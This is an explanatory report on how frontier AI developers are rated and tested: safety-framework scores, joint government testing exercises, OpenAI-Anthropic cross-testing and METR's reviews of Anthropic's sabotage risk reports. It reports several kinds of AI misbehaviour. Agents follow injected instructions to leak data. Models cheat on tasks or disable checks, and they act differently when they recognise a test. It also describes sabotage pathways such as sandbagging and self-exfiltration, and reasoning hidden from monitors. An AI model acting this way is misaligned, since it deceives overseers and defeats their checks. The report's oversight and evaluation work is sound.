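AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on a wide range of safety practices. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research, but noted that the site had last been updated in September 2025.

In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published a grading rubric for safety frameworks through GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rubric has seven criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. They proposed it without grading any company. SaferAI chose much narrower criteria so that companies would know which practice would earn a better score. A broad criterion leaves more to the grader's judgement, but it can reveal that a framework meets every specific requirement and still would not work.

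In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a set of high-priority practices for managing risk. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the four companies followed these practices to varying degrees. The researchers called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in what companies do after release.

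### Why the raters disagree

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch and the Index also consider other evidence, such as safety research and the reports companies publish about their models. Meta's framework is more explicit about how an attack might unfold and how the company will monitor a model after release, while Google DeepMind's framework uses more phrases that leave the decision to the company.

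This explains much of the disagreement with AI Lab Watch, but only some of the disagreement with the Index. The Index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so only the graders differ. They still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, and criticised Meta for narrowing the risks its framework covers. Both companies had updated their frameworks, so the Index's graders may also have judged different texts from those SaferAI rated.

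A one-point gap in SaferAI's scores means very little. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was still current in November, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised theirs during the study. But OpenAI's governance score was 38% on the July 2025 sheet and 35% in the study, while its score on one criterion, the procedure for go/no-go decisions, rose from 50% to 75%. Stelling and colleagues also report two governance scores for G42, 38% in their table and 42% in their discussion.

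Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently, so they publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score to let readers reach their own conclusions. This works well for readers interested in a particular criterion, but it doesn't make the overall ranking precise. Readers would do better to compare companies that are at least ten points apart.

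### Promises and conduct

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share results. A careful company can also get a low score because it writes little down.

SaferAI's criteria also measure whether a process exists, not whether it is any good. A company can earn marks for setting a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor. Stelling and colleagues accept all of this, but reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score is still a criticism of the framework. They say outsiders would need independent audits to find out whether a company keeps its word.

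Raters can also test the safeguards directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) announced a ranking by FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each model's safeguards reliably. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Only the models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack.

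In SaferAI's study, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for the top score, 40%, for their commitments on safeguards against misuse. Their safeguards nevertheless performed very unequally in FAR.AI's test. The comparison is rough because FAR.AI tested only one model from each company, with one set of tools, some months after SaferAI scored the frameworks. A framework may also require weaker safeguards for a less capable model. Even so, the comparison suggests that SaferAI's scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists attack.

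FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which lists the attacks that a frontier model should withstand. The standard is based only on defences that other developers already use, so, like the peer ceiling, it makes it hard for a company to claim that nobody could do better. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, but developers have no general duty to meet it.

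### Conflicts of interest

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes. G42 may have scored well simply because it took expert advice, which another company could also do. But an organisation that knows the scoring criteria can also help a client write a framework to fit them, and the score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

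G42's scores also affect the other companies, because they help set the peer ceiling. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee, while the next best company, Meta, scored 25%. With the weights on the July 2025 score sheet, leaving out G42's committee score would lower the governance ceiling by about four points and the overall ceiling by about one. SaferAI's tie to G42 is therefore a minor problem for the ceiling, but a more serious one for G42's own rank, since G42 leads Meta by only three points. SaferAI could avoid the problem by asking someone else to score any framework it has worked on.

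The Future of Life Institute has a different sort of interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. The institute's choice of indicators reflects this view, giving companies credit for answering its own survey and for supporting a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

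The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest and left all the grading to them. It also publishes the evidence they saw, so critics can check the facts. But the grades for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+, depend heavily on the experts' view that nobody has a credible plan for controlling much more powerful systems. A panel that thought the danger was smaller would probably have given higher grades.

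### Comparing scores from year to year

In its first round of ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on particular models. It now counts only the framework, so a fall in a company's score since 2024 is not good evidence that the company has become less careful. Anthropic, for example, described in 2022 how it looked for unexpected dangers in its models, but it gets no credit for this unless it commits in its framework to continue doing so.

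Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage under the old system. Finally, reports on models vary so much in detail that the researchers could not score them consistently. These are good reasons, but the change means that the 2024 and 2026 scores measure different things.

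Later rounds are easier to compare. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI was already using the 65 criteria and the percentage scale in July 2025. Differences of a few points between that round and the study could still come from rescoring, as OpenAI's governance score shows.

Comparing the texts directly is a better way to find out whether a company has weakened its promises. Stelling and colleagues did this for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's earlier version said the company would update a safety case through further attack testing and changes to its account of the threats, while the new version said it "may" do so if monitoring after release made this necessary. The earlier version named three internal councils with a role in decisions, but the new one referred only to an "appropriate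 governance function". The new version also dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds.

xAI's draft of February 2025 had promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. In the August version this promise was gone, and the company said only that it might give vetted testers fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also contained capability thresholds that the final version left out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

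Stelling and colleagues say that neither company clearly justified these changes, but they accept that a company might simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Anthropic was more open about a similar change. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and it published a long explanation of its reasons.

### Whether ratings change conduct

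Ratings could influence companies by affecting their reputations. A bad grade might put off recruits, customers or regulators, and a detailed score could help a safety team persuade its own managers. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But judging by their titles, none of the four works they cite for this is about AI companies. Three are about social responsibility and the shaming of corporate offenders. The fourth is about Nigerian teenagers' knowledge of contraception and was presumably cited by mistake.

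Z.ai may have responded to an external rating. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged it to publish a full safety framework. Four months later, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how developers could manage the risks of models that anyone can download. The timing fits, but Z.ai had already promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, under its former name, Zhipu, and was long overdue. Concordia AI may also have influenced Z.ai more than any grade did.

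Meta, another candidate, moved from sixth to fourth place in the Index between December 2025 and July 2026. The experts credited it with a more detailed framework and more testing. They also noted that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which could explain the improvement just as well.

The cases in which developers weakened their frameworks are evidence against any strong effect from ratings. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had both published ratings by the end of 2024, so xAI and Google DeepMind knew that outsiders were rating them when they revised their frameworks in 2025. Both lost marks for the changes. The Index's experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause, some of which now depend on what competitors do. xAI answered the institute's survey in earlier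 editions but not in 2026.

Without ratings, companies might have weakened more promises or published fewer frameworks. But the four companies that weakened their promises to pause include the three with the best overall grades, so a good reputation was evidently not enough to keep them from weakening the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep.

The forest certification schemes changed their standards when buyers had a reason to care. AI developers might likewise change their safety frameworks if large customers used the ratings. eWeek advises companies that buy AI services to ask suppliers to explain any significant change in their safety commitments. The risk of losing a contract would give a developer more reason to answer than a C grade would.

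To show that a rating caused a change, researchers would have to separate its influence from that of new laws, competitors and the company's own experience. They could start by having several people score the old and new versions of frameworks that companies have already revised, without knowing which version came first. They would then compare improvement on criteria that also appear in new laws with improvement on criteria that only SaferAI uses. If companies improved only where a law required it, the rating probably had little effect. Interviews with the staff who wrote the revisions could also help.

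An experiment would provide stronger evidence. In its next round of ratings, SaferAI could publish a random half of its new suggestions and withhold the rest until the companies had revised their frameworks. If the companies then adopted, say, 15% of the published suggestions and 5% of the others, publication would be the most likely explanation, because the published suggestions had been chosen at random. However, with only about a dozen companies, a few unusual ones could distort the result, and SaferAI would have to withhold potentially useful safety advice for months.

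Even a successful experiment of this kind would show only that ratings change what companies write. The researchers would also have to check whether companies kept some of their new promises. If a company had promised an annual audit, for example, the researchers could ask whether it had hired an auditor and what the auditor was allowed to see.

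## Joint testing by government institutes and by rival developers

SaferAI and similar raters mostly judge what companies write. Reviewers can learn more about the models by testing them. In joint testing, several government institutes or several developers run tests on the same models and compare their results or methods. Governments have done this since 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The governments mainly wanted to compare their testing methods, so reviewers can learn more from these exercises about measurement than about which developer is safer.

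### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety" but describes the network's work more accurately, because its joint exercises had focused on measurement from the start.

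For the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. They wanted to practise working together, so they used public tests that the model was already known to do well on. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

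The institutes' scores differed more on a reading test, and nobody could correct the gap because it came from a deliberate choice. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the Singapore and UK institutes gave basic instructions. The US score was 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

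The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether results depend on the test language. Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, using automated graders, which are AI models that mark other models' answers. The graders' results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Members also ran hacking tests on Mistral Large. This time they agreed on the instructions beforehand, which saved much of the work of reconciling results.

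Both exercises named the models they tested, but neither assessed the companies that developed them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as evidence that any system is safe to release. Meta, Mistral and Google were not required to respond.

### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

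The third exercise was the network's largest and tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led that on cybersecurity. The network published the first results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) gives a full account.

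This time the participants did not name the models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the main aim was improving testing methods, "not ranking models". Anonymity suited that aim, but it also prevented outsiders from asking a developer to explain a bad result.

To test for data leaks and fraud, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group were ordinary requests that were easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated,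 so the agents could not do real damage.

Model A, a larger closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open one, passed 23%. Rates ranged across languages from about 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. English had the highest overall rate, about 40%, but its advantage disappeared for some kinds of task.

These figures reflect more than safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use its tools properly, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong at the execution stage. A 46% pass rate therefore does not mean that the agent acted dangerously in the other 54% of tasks.

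Incompetence can also make a model look safer. Model B's pass rate on the data-leak tasks was about eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

The grading was another source of uncertainty. Two AI models judged every task, and human annotators then reviewed the same records of the agents' actions. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one judge disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

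The better judge's average error rate was about as large as the gap between the two agents' pass rates. Its mistakes might cancel out if it were equally lenient towards both agents, but only a human check could establish that. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

### Hacking tests and their settings

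For the cybersecurity work, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. The testers changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The choice of hacking exercises affected the results most. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks but 11% of the Cybench tasks, and Model F solved 57% and 8%. A developer could truthfully report either of Model E's scores on its own.

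Most of the other settings had less effect than the testers expected. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference in the main statistical analysis. Without the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues caution that a low limit could still hide what a more capable model can do.

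Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's list of key findings and the UK institute's summary instead state that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected, but the detailed results support a decline in Model E. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders cannot easily repeat the test to check which account is correct.

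Faults in the test environment were more worrying. Keyword searches found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a blocked internet connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. The agents could have worked around many of these problems, but such faults tend to make a model look less capable than it is, which would help a developer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

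Results also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. Model F solved 57% of the Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 49%. A model that solves a task twice in ten tries has a success rate of 20%, but a hacker who can keep trying needs only one success. One developer could therefore report this performance as 20% and another as 100%, depending on which measure each thought was right.

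### The Korean and Singaporean tests

In January 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes published a report on a joint exercise testing whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine office work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes eleven scenarios, such as handling a refund or onboarding a new employee. Each institute used its own software to run every scenario ten times with each of three anonymous models. An AI judge checked each run against 5 to 15 conditions, such as that no email disclosed a password.

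The table shows the share of runs that met every safety condition and the share that also completed the task correctly.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 56.9% | 34.5% | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B (larger, open) | 35.5% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C (smaller, open) | 14.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

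Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Model A's score for safe and correct work was almost five times as high in Singapore as in Korea. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

If A and B belonged to rival developers, and A's developer used the Korean set-up while B's used the Singaporean one, A would score 8.2% and B 13.6%. Readers would conclude that B was the better model, although both institutes found that A was better. Comparisons between frontier developers' published results can mislead in the same way when each developer uses its own test software.

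One remedy would be for every developer to test a common reference model alongside its own. With B as the reference, A's score for safe and correct work was 2.9 times B's in Singapore and 2.8 times B's in Korea. These ratios are close, but B's Korean score comes from only three successful runs, and the ratios for full safety alone were 1.6 in Singapore and 2.6 in Korea. A reference model would have ranked A and B correctly here, but it would not have reliably shown how far apart they were.

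The exercise also produced a safety score that means very little. In Korea, Models B and C both met about 60% of the safety conditions that applied to them. But Model C completed so little of the work that 82% of its safety conditions never applied. For example, a model that never sends an email cannot email confidential data to the wrong person. If the institutes had not recorded these cases separately, C might have looked as safe as B or safer.

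UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul and does not mention a fourth exercise by the whole network.

### Government tests before release

Governments can also test a developer's model before its public release, which is closer to reviewing a safety case. The British and American institutes did this together with an Anthropic model in late 2024. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, called the joint test one of the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. Hersey also noted that the UK seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit their models for testing, and that the American institute's future was in doubt.

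The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remains in the network, whose published work has focused on shared testing methods rather than joint verdicts on new models. Two institutes that test the same company's model can check each other's work, but they still have no rival developer's safety case for comparison.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

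In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a more direct comparison, in which each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. OpenAI's staff used the same interface to Anthropic's models as any paying customer. Both companies turned off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

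OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. The table gives OpenAI's main findings, with "scheming" covering behaviour such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Subject | What OpenAI found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user contradicts them | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | OpenAI had designed the prompts to exploit weaknesses in its own models |
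| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of Claude | Grading errors explained most of the gap on the main test |
| Avoiding invented facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors | The models could not search the web |
| Scheming | Almost no difference between the companies | Most scenarios targeted OpenAI's smaller models |

The jailbreak test shows how easily a company can be unfair to a rival by accident. OpenAI asked each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, and an automated grader scored the answers. When staff read the answers, they found that the grader often missed a refusal if the model redirected the conversation instead of bluntly saying no. The grader made this mistake with every model but more often with Claude, perhaps because OpenAI had built the grader around the way its own models refuse. The test of conflicting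 instructions was probably biased in Claude's favor, since the attacks were tailored to OpenAI's models.

Identical conditions are not always fair either. In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models have an extra channel for a developer's instructions, and o3 scored above 98% when OpenAI used it. Claude has no such channel, so OpenAI left those scores out of the comparison. This made the conditions more equal but removed a safeguard that OpenAI's customers can use.

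OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact comparison and warned against sweeping conclusions. It thought Anthropic's tests had mostly confirmed OpenAI's existing research priorities, though some covered unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's own tests had neglected. It also concluded that more standardised test software would make future rounds easier. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

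It is hard to tell whether the exercise changed either company's conduct. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month, but it had already been working on the same problems. It also recommended that Anthropic pay attention to how often Claude refused factual questions and how often its answers were wrong. This resembles a peer reviewer's advice, except that Anthropic did not have to follow it or explain why not. OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot, and it is unclear whether the companies have held another.

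### What a test result adds to a safety case

A test is most useful to a reviewer when its result contradicts the developer's claim. If a developer argues that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and a government institute gets the model to do it, the argument fails, even if the institute used different software or a different temperature setting. The institute only has to confirm that the model really did the task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance document, warns that models sometimes score well by cheating, for instance by finding the answers online or disabling a check that they would fail.

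A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Before accepting a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability, a reviewer would want to know how hard the testers tried and whether anyone could have completed the tasks in that environment.

If the safety case relies on safeguards, the test has to include them. OpenAI and Anthropic had relaxed some of theirs, so their results provide little evidence of how well the complete products resist attack. The results are more relevant to the argument that a model can be trusted not to misbehave, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the network's third exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity and apply for a social security number complied, and described its work as a simulation. In English, Model A showed such awareness at least twice and Model B at least five times. NAAIMES adds that a model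 may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Even a perfect test would cover only part of a safety case. To assess the rest, reviewers need the developer's reasoning and often its unpublished evidence, which METR has examined at four companies.

Reviewers also have to decide what kind of comparison they want. NAAIMES recommends always marking the models' answers with the same criteria and graders, but it is more flexible about how testers obtain those answers. To learn how models respond to one particular prompt, testers should give every model that prompt. They may need different prompts to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

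A safety case that claims a model is unable to do something dangerous depends on the model's best performance, so testing different models with identical prompts could be misleading. A fairer rule would require comparable effort, such as the same number of days spent improving the prompts, and would have every developer record what it tried.

### From joint exercises to guidance

The network's guidance, completed in July 2026, includes several lessons from the exercises. In 2024 the institutes needed each other's code and logs to find out why their maths scores differed, so the network now advises testers to keep full logs and record the exact model version, prompts and settings. Because automated graders made mistakes in the second and third exercises, it advises testers to check a representative sample of the graders' verdicts against human judgement. It also advises them to improve their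 prompts on one part of a test and report results from another, so that they do not tune the prompts to the questions they report on.

In this respect the institutes acted as one another's peers. They tried the same task in different ways, had to account for the differences, and then wrote common guidance. American draft guidance also had a large influence. CAISI (2026) said that the preliminary consensus the members reached in San Diego reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft on automated tests that it had released for public comment. The network's document builds on that draft and refers readers to it for detail.

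The guidance is voluntary and addresses third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It does not oblige developers to use the network's methods in their safety cases, and it covers only automated tests, mainly of what models know and can do. NAAIMES left out the following:

- trials that measure how much a model helps people do something, and tests of agents, both of which can support or undermine an argument that a model is incapable of harm;
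- attacks on safeguards, which an argument from control depends on;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, which bear on whether people can trust it;
- the interpretation of results.

The network therefore has an agreed method for some of the simpler evidence in a safety case, but not for most of the evidence that developers would argue about. It chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. According to UK AISI, members plan to work on agents next, where they could use what they learned in the third exercise.

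The EU has gone further towards a required standard. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for tests that are sound, reflect real conditions and can be reproduced by others. The code predates the network's guidance, so it was not based on it. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the EU, ran some of the hacking tests itself. The office could draw on that experience when judging whether a developer's own tests are good enough.

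## Reviews with access to unpublished evidence

METR has examined unpublished evidence at Anthropic several times since 2025, and in early 2026 it gathered such evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct claims that readers of the public documents could not check. METR has said much less about how the four companies compare.

### Which safety arguments are public

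Anthropic has published at least four documents that argue that risk is at a stated level. The first two cover sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The other two are broader risk reports, which Anthropic's policy now commits it to publishing.

| Document | Coverage | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk very low but not negligible |
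| Sabotage Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk very low but not negligible |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Very low risk from automated research, one of several subjects |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | February to July 2026 | Low risk from misalignment and from automated research |

These documents are similar enough to compare. In 2025 Anthropic's first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. For Opus 4.6 it relied more on evidence about the model's goals. Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to make this shift from inability arguments to trustworthiness arguments as models improved.

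The comparison also showed that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 left out an assumption from the pilot report. Anthropic had assumed in the pilot that no other major developer used a Claude model at scale, which mattered because another company might have weaker safeguards. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked Anthropic to restore the assumption.

Comparing companies is much harder because other developers often present their evidence in a different form. A system card, the document that accompanies a new model, reports test results and safeguards, and any argument about risk may be scattered through it. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR made the assessment itself after asking OpenAI to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

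Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how other companies handle practical problems, but the documents seldom contain enough detail to copy a method.

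Risk reports from two companies might also cover different dangers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's latest report is 186 pages long and rates four kinds of threat. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls it odd that cyberattacks are not among them. OpenAI and Google both set thresholds for cyber risk in their safety frameworks. A reader can follow how Anthropic's arguments have changed, but has too little comparable material to judge whose safety case is strongest.

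### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had identified eight ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic then made four claims that counted against all eight pathways:

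1. Its training methods were relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous and consistent goals of its own.
2. Its tests and monitoring, and its study of the model's inner workings, had found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this assessment.
4. The model's ability to reason secretly and carry out long-term plans was too limited for it to do ambitious harm easily under the existing security and monitoring.

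The first three claims support an argument from trustworthiness, and the fourth combines arguments from inability and control. Much depends on the third claim, because a clean result is weak evidence if the model can fake it.

METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also saw a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. A small group at METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft, and asked for more information on over two dozen points.

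METR judged whether Anthropic had presented enough information for each claim and whether the reasoning was sound, and said whether it agreed. It classed each objection as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would have made it reject the report's main conclusion. METR had no critical objections.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It accepted Anthropic's conclusions on five of the eight pathways and mostly accepted the other three, where Anthropic relied more on its alignment tests. METR was not certain that the model was unable to hide dangerous goals.

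METR raised a major objection to those alignment tests. Many of them used artificial scenarios, including traps that tempted the model to misbehave, and METR thought models could recognise such scenarios as tests. It wanted Anthropic to find out how often this happened and whether it changed the model's behaviour.

METR also knew of bad behaviour that the alignment tests had not caught. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR did not consider the comparison rigorous. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but the tests' failure to catch it made it more plausible that Anthropic had missed something worse.

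The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom said in the end that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Three had originally said this was likely and two had thought it was already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

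Anthropic settled some of METR's doubts by answering questions privately. It had used an automated scan to check whether its training exercises rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR first considered the evidence from this scan a significant weakness. Anthropic then shared more results and explained that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises but staff had done a basic check of those. After that, METR considered the objection minor.

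Other answers raised new doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to do so. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. Readers of the public report did not have the information that led METR to change its views.

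METR also examined the five redactions and judged them all reasonable, although it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions.

By the time METR finished its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record. Some of its confidence therefore came from the model's release, which a safety case is supposed to justify beforehand.

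### What changed by March

METR sent Anthropic its first review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March, and METR finished a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* the next day. The second review dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

One significant objection was to Anthropic's first claim. Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance, as the main way dangerous goals could arise. METR replied that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training. After the revision, METR moved from mostly agreeing with the claim to agreeing with it. The other significant objection was that Anthropic did not say clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

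Both of METR's major disagreements remained. It was uncertain about the third claim and thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic could clarify an argument within a week but needed new experiments to answer METR's doubts about the tests.

METR recommended several such experiments, including some on whether the model recognised when it was being tested. It also advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from about 10% of use to nearly all of it. METR does not mention any requirement that Anthropic follow this advice or explain why it declined.

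METR published both reviews and advises readers to use the February one because it assesses the report as METR first received it. Readers who saw only the March review would not know how much of the improvement had followed outside criticism.

### Corrections to the pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows the value of detailed questions. It includes the checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. METR asked, for example, whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether the model had important capabilities that METR did not know about.

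Another question concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down but still reason that way.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem for several models. This is the clearest example of a review uncovering a developer's factual error.

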